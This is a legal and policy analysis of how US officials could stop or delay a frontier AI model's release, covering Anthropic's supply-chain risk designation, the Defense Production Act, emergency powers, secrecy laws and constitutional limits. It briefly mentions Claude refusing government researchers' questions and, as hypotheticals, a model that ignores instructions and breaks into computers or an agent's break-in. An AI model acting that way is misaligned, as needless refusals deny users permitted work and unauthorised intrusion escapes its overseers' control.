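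The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents and gave them little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin's reading of the facts is more convincing. But the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it applied a broader statute, so both rulings can stand.

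The courts contradict each other about motive. The majority in Washington held that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, had prompted the designation. The timing partly supports this, because Hegseth threatened the penalty two days before Amodei publicly refused. However, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and a ban on all business with military contractors goes far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier.

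On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still protects the company from the wider measures.

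### What the contract was worth

Anthropic put its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $14 billion in February 2026, and Reuters reported, citing one source, that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cause much larger losses, cutting its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The table shows this as $2 billion, the lowest figure that fits the phrase.

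| | Amount per year | Share of February revenue | Share of July revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, at its maximum | $100 million | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| Losses Anthropic feared, at their lowest | $2 billion | 14% | 3% |

Anthropic's government contracts together bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to its share prospectus, as described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. So the government's threat to stop buying was weak, and most of the pressure came from what other customers might do.

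Anthropic's annualised revenue more than quadrupled between February and July, although the section 4713 designation was in force from March. Revenue might have grown faster without the designation, and the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic was probably the measure that frightened customers most, and the government has conceded in court that no statute authorised it.

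### The effect on contractors

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is separate from the Pentagon. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and didn't know what to do about products already built with Claude.

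When the Justice Department defended the section 3252 designation in court, it described a much narrower rule than Hegseth's post had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said contractors could still use Claude for anything other than Pentagon work, and could even use it as a tool for writing software for a national security system.

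A supplier loses some ordinary business even under a narrow designation. A contractor may have to certify that its Pentagon work does not involve Claude, which means finding out where its staff and suppliers use the model. If it sells similar software to private customers, dropping Claude everywhere may be easier than maintaining two versions. It might also worry about becoming the next target. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (March 2026) warned that the Pentagon might threaten companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the government.

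None of this made Anthropic accept the term. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company still refused to let the Pentagon use its models for weapons development or battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon had got Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions through ordinary negotiation, and punishing the company doesn't seem to have won anything more. The Pentagon also weakened its own threat by showing that it wanted the product. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he issued the ultimatum, and by late April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos. A small developer that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would presumably have given in.

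### Could a contract make a developer wait?

Hegseth's "any lawful use" term weakens a developer's control over how the government uses a model. But it shows that a department can put one condition into all its AI contracts with a single memo, and a department could add a safety condition the same way. Such a clause might require a developer to tell CAISI when a model crosses a danger threshold, let officials test it, and wait 30 days before offering it to anyone.

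Notice would be the easiest of these to obtain, because it requires little from the developer. Testing should not be much harder, since the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before the military uses it. A clause could move some of that testing to before the public launch.

A contract is less likely to persuade a developer to delay a release. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $2.5 billion every two weeks. If waiting two weeks to release a model cost it 4% of that, it would lose $100 million, as much as the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a year. A developer that reasoned this way would turn down the contract, or sign it and accept termination when it had an important model to release. The agency could sue for damages, but it would have difficulty putting a dollar value on harm to the public. The clause could also be challenged in court,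 because an agency that controls sales to everyone else looks more like a regulator than a customer.

The government could get more leverage by extending the clause to its contractors. If companies with federal contracts could use only models whose developers had agreed to notice and testing, a developer that refused would risk losing far more revenue. Lin's ruling suggests that officials would need clear legal authority for this, particularly if the rule covered contractors' private work.

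A supply-chain designation would be a poor substitute for such a clause, because it protects the government's own systems. An agency could perhaps use section 4713 against a model that had ignored instructions and broken into other computers, since that model might do the same inside the agency. The statute would be much harder to use against a model whose main danger is that it could help a stranger with a biological weapon. The appeals court's ruling may even discourage safeguards, because the majority treated Claude's refusals as evidence of risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies could now use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans.

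Whatever the government does as a customer, the developer can still sell the model to everyone else. The Pentagon had been excluding Anthropic for three months when the company released Fable 5 to the public in June. When officials wanted the model taken offline, they had to use export law.

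## Could the Defense Production Act or emergency powers stop a model?

The Defense Production Act and emergency powers probably could not stop an American developer from releasing a model to Americans. Officials could use the Act to get a model's test results, put government orders ahead of other customers' and protect developers that agree to pause together. They could use emergency and secrecy laws to cut off foreign users, ban Chinese models or keep nuclear weapon designs secret. But none of these laws clearly lets officials forbid a release because a model is dangerous.

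### What is left of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the government requisition private property, which would have been the most direct way to take a model from its developer. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Title I of the current Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders first, and allocate resources. Section 705 lets him collect information from companies. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under an agreement he has approved. The Act also funds production through loans, purchases and subsidies, but these give officials much the same leverage as any other contract.

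| What officials might want | Title I: priorities and allocation | Section 705: information | Section 708: voluntary agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Only for a product they are buying | Yes | If developers agree to share them |
| Government work first | Yes | No | If developers agree |
| Computing capacity diverted | Yes, though allocation is untested here | No | If developers agree |
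| A joint pause | No | No | Yes, among those that sign |
| A release forbidden | Doubtful | No | No, because any developer can decline |

### Putting government work first

Under Title I, an agency can give an order a priority rating, and the supplier must then fill it before any unrated order. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, runs the system. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock and colleagues point out that official guidance also covers cyberattacks and pandemics.

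An agency could therefore order a developer to use a new model to search federal systems for flaws before serving its commercial customers. This would be useful in a period like the 27 days before Astra's release, because defenders would not have to rely on the developer to volunteer early access.

A rated order might also delay a launch as a side effect. A developer needs a lot of computing capacity to serve the public, and a large enough government order could use up that capacity. Officials could also place the order with the cloud company that rents chips to the developer. But they would need to want the work, because if they ordered it only to keep the chips busy, the developer could argue that the order was a disguised ban.

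### Could allocation stop a release?

The allocation power is the more powerful half of Title I. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way he thinks necessary for national defence. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use it to create a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models.

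Officials have an even better argument under the Commerce Department's regulations, which allow an allocation directive to require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to prohibit the use of particular facilities. Commerce could perhaps rely on that wording to order a developer not to run a particular model in its data centres.

The argument against this is stronger, because allocation is meant for shortages. The same regulations allow it only when priority orders can't meet defence needs or would severely disrupt normal supply, and they forbid using it to ration goods or services at the retail level. Before the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional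 Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of any use of Title I.

A dangerous model isn't scarce in this sense. The developer can serve the military and the public at once, and officials would be keeping the model from the public because it was harmful, not because the military needed more of it. Chips do run short, so allocating them fits the Act better. That could slow the training of the next model, but a developer needs far less computing capacity to offer a finished model to a small number of customers.

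Past use also suggests that the Act is better suited to supplying a product than to stopping one. Bullock and colleagues found in 2024 that no administration had used allocation since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations did use the Act to influence whom private companies sold to, when they made gas and electricity suppliers keep serving California utilities, but that kept energy available.

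The penalties are also light. A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison, compared with 20 years under export law. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so officials would probably need a court order to force compliance from one determined to refuse.

### Demanding test results

Section 705 is the government's best existing tool for getting information. It lets officials demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. They could ask for the scores and raw results that OpenAI left out of its August notice about Astra. They might also claim a right to examine the model itself, though a developer could reply that inspecting property doesn't include weeks of adversarial testing.

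The Biden administration's use of section 705 was slow. It issued the executive order on 30 October 2023, and Commerce had started requiring reports by 29 January 2024, 91 days later. That is more than three times the interval between OpenAI's notice and Astra's release. A subpoena to one company could be much quicker.

Critics made two legal objections to the 2023 order: that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues reject both, arguing that Section 705 doesn't require an emergency and that safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. They cite a 2018 government survey of the supply chain for the C-17 military aircraft, which included more than ten pages on security spending.

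They are more concerned that the order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected that even ordinary peacetime surveys would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses. No court had ruled on the reporting requirement when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

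The revocation ended the reporting programme but left section 705 intact. The Trump administration could use that section to legally require the incident reports that the Super Intelligence Force demanded in October 2026.

### Coordinating a joint pause

Developers who agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case, because competitors normally may not restrict supply together. Section 708 gives them a defence if they act under a government-approved agreement. Bullock and colleagues think such an agreement could cover a pause, or a set pace for increasing the size of training runs.

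This would address Anthropic's worry that pausing alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. It also wouldn't depend on proving that the president can ban a model. But a developer could refuse to join, and the one furthest ahead would have the most to lose by joining. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

The procedure is slow too. In June 2026 Trump invoked section 708 to let weapons manufacturers work together on munitions shortages. The agreement had been in preparation for nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took about three months to set up a similar agreement on medical supplies in 2020, during the pandemic.

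Officials could save this time by negotiating the terms in advance, so that a pause would begin when one member's model crossed a danger threshold. The attorney general would have to consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. This is a sensible check, because companies with weaker models would profit from keeping the best one off the market.

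### The legal question in the February threat

AP reported that Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic could have meant that the Pentagon would force the company to remove either the restrictions in its contract or the safety limits built into the model itself. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that both would be unprecedented.

Anthropic could have used a Commerce Department rule that lets a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic had no fixed terms, since it had already given the military a looser usage policy than other customers. Neither side had a clearly better case on this point.

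Anthropic had a stronger case against changing the model, because Commerce's rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a retrained Claude would arguably be a new product. But this protection comes from the regulations, while the Act itself lets the president require anyone he finds capable of filling an order to accept it, and Anthropic was capable of retraining Claude. Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the 2024 review, told AP that the government might try to overrule an objection and that a lawsuit was realistic if neither side backed down.

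The courts never had to decide, because by 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman was threatening only to end the partnership and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials would have struggled to use both threats at once, because they would have been arguing that Claude was essential but also too dangerous to buy.

A win for the Pentagon would have been little help to an official trying to stop a dangerous model, because a rated order, like any other government purchase, leaves the developer free to sell the model to everyone else. The February threat also shows that officials might use the Act to make a developer remove safeguards instead of adding them.

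### Is the Act in force in December 2026?

The Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. It had lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. Congress revived it until January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law later moved the expiry date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

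Government funding was due to run out on the same day, and as of 3 December Congress had not yet passed a new spending law (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). The administration had reportedly suggested extending funding to 31 March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Extending funding wouldn't automatically extend the Act. Congress would have to include another extension of the Act, which seems likely since it did so in September.

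If the Act lapsed, the government would lose the Act's powers to compel companies. When it expired in 2025, the loss of priority ratings probably had the widest effect on contractors, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Section 705 would also lapse. Section 708 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so it would survive. For a while, officials might therefore be able to approve a joint pause but not use the Act to demand test results.

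A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. The limit would probably not stop a president from using Title I against an AI threat, since he could declare the emergency himself.

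### Sanctions and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. He can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

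IEEPA covers services, so officials who used it to cut off foreign users wouldn't have to show that a model's answer is an export, as they would under export law. In 2024, the Treasury used IEEPA to stop Americans from providing some cloud and IT services to Russia.

The best argument for applying emergency powers to a domestic release is that foreign hackers would exploit the model and foreign investors own part of its developer. Courts have sometimes read a foreign "interest" in property broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, on the theory that foreigners were the real beneficiaries of its money.

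Banning sales by an American company to Americans would go much further. If a few foreign shareholders were enough to trigger these powers, the president could take control of almost any large American company after declaring an emergency, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling makes this more likely. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held six to three that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to tax them. The ruling largely doesn't affect the power to ban transactions, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" them. But it suggests that the Court won't find a major new power in a few general words, particularly one that earlier presidents never claimed. A developer could make the same argument against a ban on domestic AI sales, and against a broad reading of allocation under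 the Defense Production Act.

IEEPA also contains the exception for "informational materials" that Legion LegalTech invoked against the June export order. The exception covers imports and exports in any format, but it excludes some material, including disclosures that the Espionage Act forbids. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress passed a law specifically for TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

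The exception might protect published weights better than it protects a hosted model's answers. Treasury rules generally don't apply it to material that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal. Published weights are already complete, whereas a hosted model produces an answer only after the user asks for it. This is awkward because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Technology from foreign adversaries

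Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department ban dealings in information technology that poses an unacceptable risk, if a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier. The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. In 2024, the department used the order to ban the sale of antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company.

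The order could help with Chinese models. Commerce might, for instance, stop American cloud companies from offering DeepSeek or Kimi, though people could still run copies they had already downloaded.

Officials could also argue that the order covers an American product built on a Chinese model's weights, because a Chinese company designed an essential part of it. They couldn't plausibly argue this about a model that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained from scratch. Because the order rests on IEEPA, the exception for informational materials applies here too. The 2020 TikTok ban relied on the emergency declared in this order.

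### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 has separate rules for radio and wire. If the president proclaims a war, a disaster or another national emergency, he can close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Those devices probably don't include computers and servers, despite what Bullock and colleagues suggested, because the text covers only devices suitable for use as navigational aids more than five miles away. Congress chose that wording in 1951 because it was worried about enemy bombers following American signals.

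The rule on wire communication fits better. It lets the president close a facility for wire communication or put it under government control, and the Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to sending messages. A data centre sends a model's answers over cables, so officials could argue that it qualifies as such a facility.

To use this power, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The war with Iran makes that requirement easier to meet in 2026 than it would have been a few years earlier. The harder problem is that a data centre mainly performs computation and sends messages only to deliver the results. If sending results over a cable is enough to bring a facility under this power, the president could close almost any online business during a war. Closing a data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that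 use the same building for unrelated work.

### Secrecy laws

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when somebody files a patent application. If a defence agency concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

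A developer that tried to patent a new training method could receive such an order. The best argument for applying the order to a model's release is that the public could work out the secret method from the published model. But the developer can avoid an order by not applying for a patent, and most of what makes a frontier model valuable is easier to protect as a trade secret. Even under an order, the developer could probably offer a hosted model that didn't reveal how the invention worked.

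The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats data about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, even if no one files an application. The data stays restricted unless the government declassifies it. It is a crime to disclose the data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

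In 1979, the Carter administration got a court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews and had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

This is the best statutory basis for stopping an American developer from releasing a model to Americans. If tests showed that the model could produce a workable bomb design, the developer could hardly deny having reason to expect harm. The argument would be strongest against publishing the weights, because users could then remove any filter on nuclear questions.

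However, the Act covers only nuclear information. A developer could block answers containing that information and still release a hosted model that helped people with pathogens or cyberattacks. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration jointly built a filter for nuclear questions in 2025. Bullock and colleagues thought it somewhat unlikely that the government would use the Act to control models without new legislation.

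### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Reach | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | The president considers an order necessary for national defence | Puts government work first and may delay a launch | Covers what the government buys, not what others may buy |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | A shortage that priority orders can't solve | Diverts chips and might restrict a data centre | A dangerous model isn't a scarce resource |
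| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Officials need the information to administer the Act | Obtains test results and other records | Gives no power to act on the results |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A threat to national defence and willing companies | Protects a joint pause from antitrust claims | No company has to join |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Cuts off foreign users | Needs a foreign interest, and exempts informational materials |
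| Executive Order 13873 | Risky technology from a foreign adversary's supplier | Bans dealings in Chinese or Russian models | Doesn't cover models that American companies build themselves |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed state or threat of war, for wire facilities | Might close a data centre | A data centre may not be a communication facility |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that worries a defence agency | Keeps a training method secret | The developer can choose not to apply |
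| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons data and reason to expect harm | Could block the release of that data, and perhaps of weights that can produce it | Doesn't cover biological or cyber risks |

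## What limits does the US Constitution set on an order to halt a release?

The US Constitution probably lets Congress authorise officials to halt the release of a dangerous model, but it gives the president little power to do so without Congress. No current statute clearly authorises such an order, so a developer challenging one would first argue that officials had no authority to issue it. The developer could then argue that the order restricts speech, that officials gave it no fair hearing, or that the government owes it compensation.

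### The president's own power

The leading case is still *Youngstown*, on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills to maintain steel production during the Korean War. Truman could lawfully have used the Taft–Hartley Act to order strikers back to work for eighty days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and decided against it.

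Courts rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which describes three situations. As Constitutional Law Reporter summarises it, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight" and must rely on his own constitutional powers. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson placed the steel seizure in this category.

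An order to halt a domestic release would probably fall in the twilight zone today, because Congress has neither passed the pending bills on frontier AI nor voted them down. Jackson thought outcomes there depended more on the pressure of events than on legal theory. A president would therefore have a decent case for shutting down a model during an attack on the power grid, but a much weaker one for acting on tests showing that a model might help an attacker.

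Even if a president can point to a statute, it may not be explicit enough. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have "no doubt" that a licensing scheme for AI models would raise the same issue. The government could reply that delaying one model for a few weeks is a much smaller step than licensing an industry, but the developer would point out that officials could use the same power on every other model.

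Courts have not settled how far the major questions doctrine applies to national security. In the tariff case, *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts rejected the argument that emergencies and foreign affairs are exempt from it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) reports that only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs. An official who stretched an old statute to halt a release would have to persuade some justices from at least one of those groups.

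### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", and courts have gone furthest in applying it to source code, the text that programmers write and read. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department used export rules to stop him from publishing the program or his paper about it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

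Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that this ruling has no legal force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the dispute ended before the rehearing. The majority had also declined to decide whether object code, the form that computers run, is speech, so Mark and Scher are mistaken when they write that the court denied object code protection.

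Two other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech, while letting the government regulate what the code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the judges held that the First Amendment protects source code but that courts should take its function into account. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the judges upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs.

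Model weights look less like speech than source code does. Rozenshtein argues that people don't use weights to communicate with each other, and that even a skilled engineer can't read them. He allows that restricting weights could still violate users' rights, just as banning a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code isn't speech. But most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights.

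Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that weights encode a huge collection of speech that the developer has selected and arranged, and that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expression. Paradis adds that people can't read a digital photograph in its raw form any more than they can read weights.

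Paradis is right that a file can be speech even if people can't read it. But a photo file decodes into the picture the photographer took, whereas a frontier model writes answers that its developer never considered and may disagree with. That makes the model more like a tool for producing speech than a collection of speech. The First Amendment also protects such tools, though less strongly.

Whether a model's answers count as speech is a separate question. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, attacks that line as contrary to law and logic. Peter Salib, a law professor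 at the University of Houston, supports Conway's side, arguing that no human can specify or predict in much detail what a model will say.

TechFreedom's better argument is that users have a right to receive a model's answers. The Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans had a right to receive foreign communist propaganda by mail, even though its foreign authors may have had no constitutional rights. A user who asks a model about tax policy seems to have a similar interest in receiving the reply. The argument is weaker when a model acts instead of informing someone. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), an appeals court refused to treat a program's trading signals as protected speech because customers were supposed to follow them mechanically. The case for treating an AI agent's break-in to a computer as speech is even weaker.

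The answer matters because it affects which test a court applies.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The order doesn't restrict speech | A conceivable legitimate reason | Most business regulation passes |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The order targets what something does, and restricts speech only as a side effect | An important interest, and a restriction not much broader than necessary | The DVD order in *Corley* passed |
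| Strict scrutiny | The order singles out speech for its content | A compelling interest, and a closely tailored restriction | A Florida ban on judicial candidates asking for donations passed in 2015 |
| Prior restraint | The order forbids publication in advance | Near-certain, grave and immediate harm | The Pentagon Papers order failed |

### Stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is published, and courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration six to three in *New York Times v. United States*. Justice Stewart thought the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable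 damage". Justice White noted that Congress hadn't authorised such bans, and left open whether he would have decided differently if it had.

Congress had legislated on nuclear secrets, which helps explain why the government won its case against *The Progressive* in 1979. The judge thought the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb met Stewart's test, and he relied on the injunction power in the Atomic Energy Act. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom for a while, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to deaths in a nuclear war.

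An official worried about a pathogen would make the same argument. But *The Progressive* is a weak precedent because a trial court decided it and no appeals court reviewed the decision. The government also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher warned in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The Hugging Face breach has since given officials a real incident to cite, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe.

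The courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes, as long as officials can't delay a decision indefinitely. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Baltimore cinema manager who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. It held that a censor must quickly either license a film or go to court to block it, must carry the burden of proof, and may hold up the film only briefly before the court rules. The courts also require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. A scheme that applies regardless of content, such as a permit system for events in a park, doesn't need all of these safeguards.

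*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the most helpful recent case for the government. Congress had given TikTok's Chinese owner 270 days to sell the app or lose US distribution. The Supreme Court assumed that the law restricted speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld it. The justices deferred heavily to Congress's and the executive's judgement that China might collect data on 170 million American users, and didn't demand proof that China had already misused it.

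A developer would point out that the TikTok case involved a foreign adversary and that the justices called their ruling narrow. The justices relied on the concern about users' data rather than on what users might see. A law about what a model tells people would be harder to justify without reference to content. The justices were also reviewing an act of Congress, so a president acting alone shouldn't expect the same deference.

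### Can a licensing law survive?

Mark and Scher think a law requiring government approval before release can survive even if courts treat models as speech, provided it includes safeguards like those in *Freedman*. Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein reach a similar conclusion about safety laws in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They compare such laws to a ban on fires in a dry year, which stops protesters from burning effigies but isn't aimed at protest.

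Paradis doubts that courts will see it that way. He would apply strict scrutiny to any law that targets the size, development or distribution of language models. He thinks some laws could survive this, especially in national security, and accepts that the government could probably ban AI systems from giving instructions for making illegal drugs. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, similarly told the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor any restrictions on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

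Much of this disagreement would narrow if a law specified the danger it was meant to prevent. A law that requires a licence for every model above a certain size burdens a lot of harmless speech. One that applies only when evaluations show that a model can help an amateur make a weapon is easier to defend under either legal test. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies, which would make it awkward for those companies to call the categories unreasonable. But the companies can rewrite their policies, so the law would need to set its own thresholds.

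Mark and Scher's argument about national security is less convincing. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in settling disputes peacefully. But that ban covered only work done for or with those groups, not independent speech. A developer that releases a model to the public isn't working with terrorists, though some terrorists may use the model. Mark and Scher both favour licensing, and the institute that supervised the project calls the analysis a starting point in its introduction to Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).

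They also see a practical problem with clear standards, because agencies write them slowly. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 60, and review of the final rule 90 more, for a total of 240 days. That is nearly nine times the interval between OpenAI's notice about Astra and its release. Congress can shorten the process, but an agency would still have to finish most of this work before a notice arrives.

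### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", and it also protects companies. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake, how much a better procedure would reduce that risk, and how much it would burden the government.

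This duty applies even when national security is at stake. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2014 that officials should first have told Ralls of the action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. They could keep the classified evidence secret.

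In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, in a case about Chicago's attempt to destroy rotten poultry in cold storage. A model that is helping attackers today is a similar emergency, but a finished model that the developer plans to release in three weeks is not, because there is time for a hearing first.

The June order against Anthropic was weak by this standard. Lutnick's letter gave no explanation, and the two sides disagreed about technical facts that a short hearing might have clarified. The government could have argued that it had to act immediately because Fable 5 was already public. That might excuse the lack of a hearing on 12 June, but it is a poor excuse for giving no reasons afterwards.

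At present a developer can sell a model without permission, so an order to halt a release takes away something it already has. Under a licensing law, a first-time applicant would have a weaker claim than a company whose licence officials want to cancel. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licences that expire, so that no developer gains a permanent right to one.

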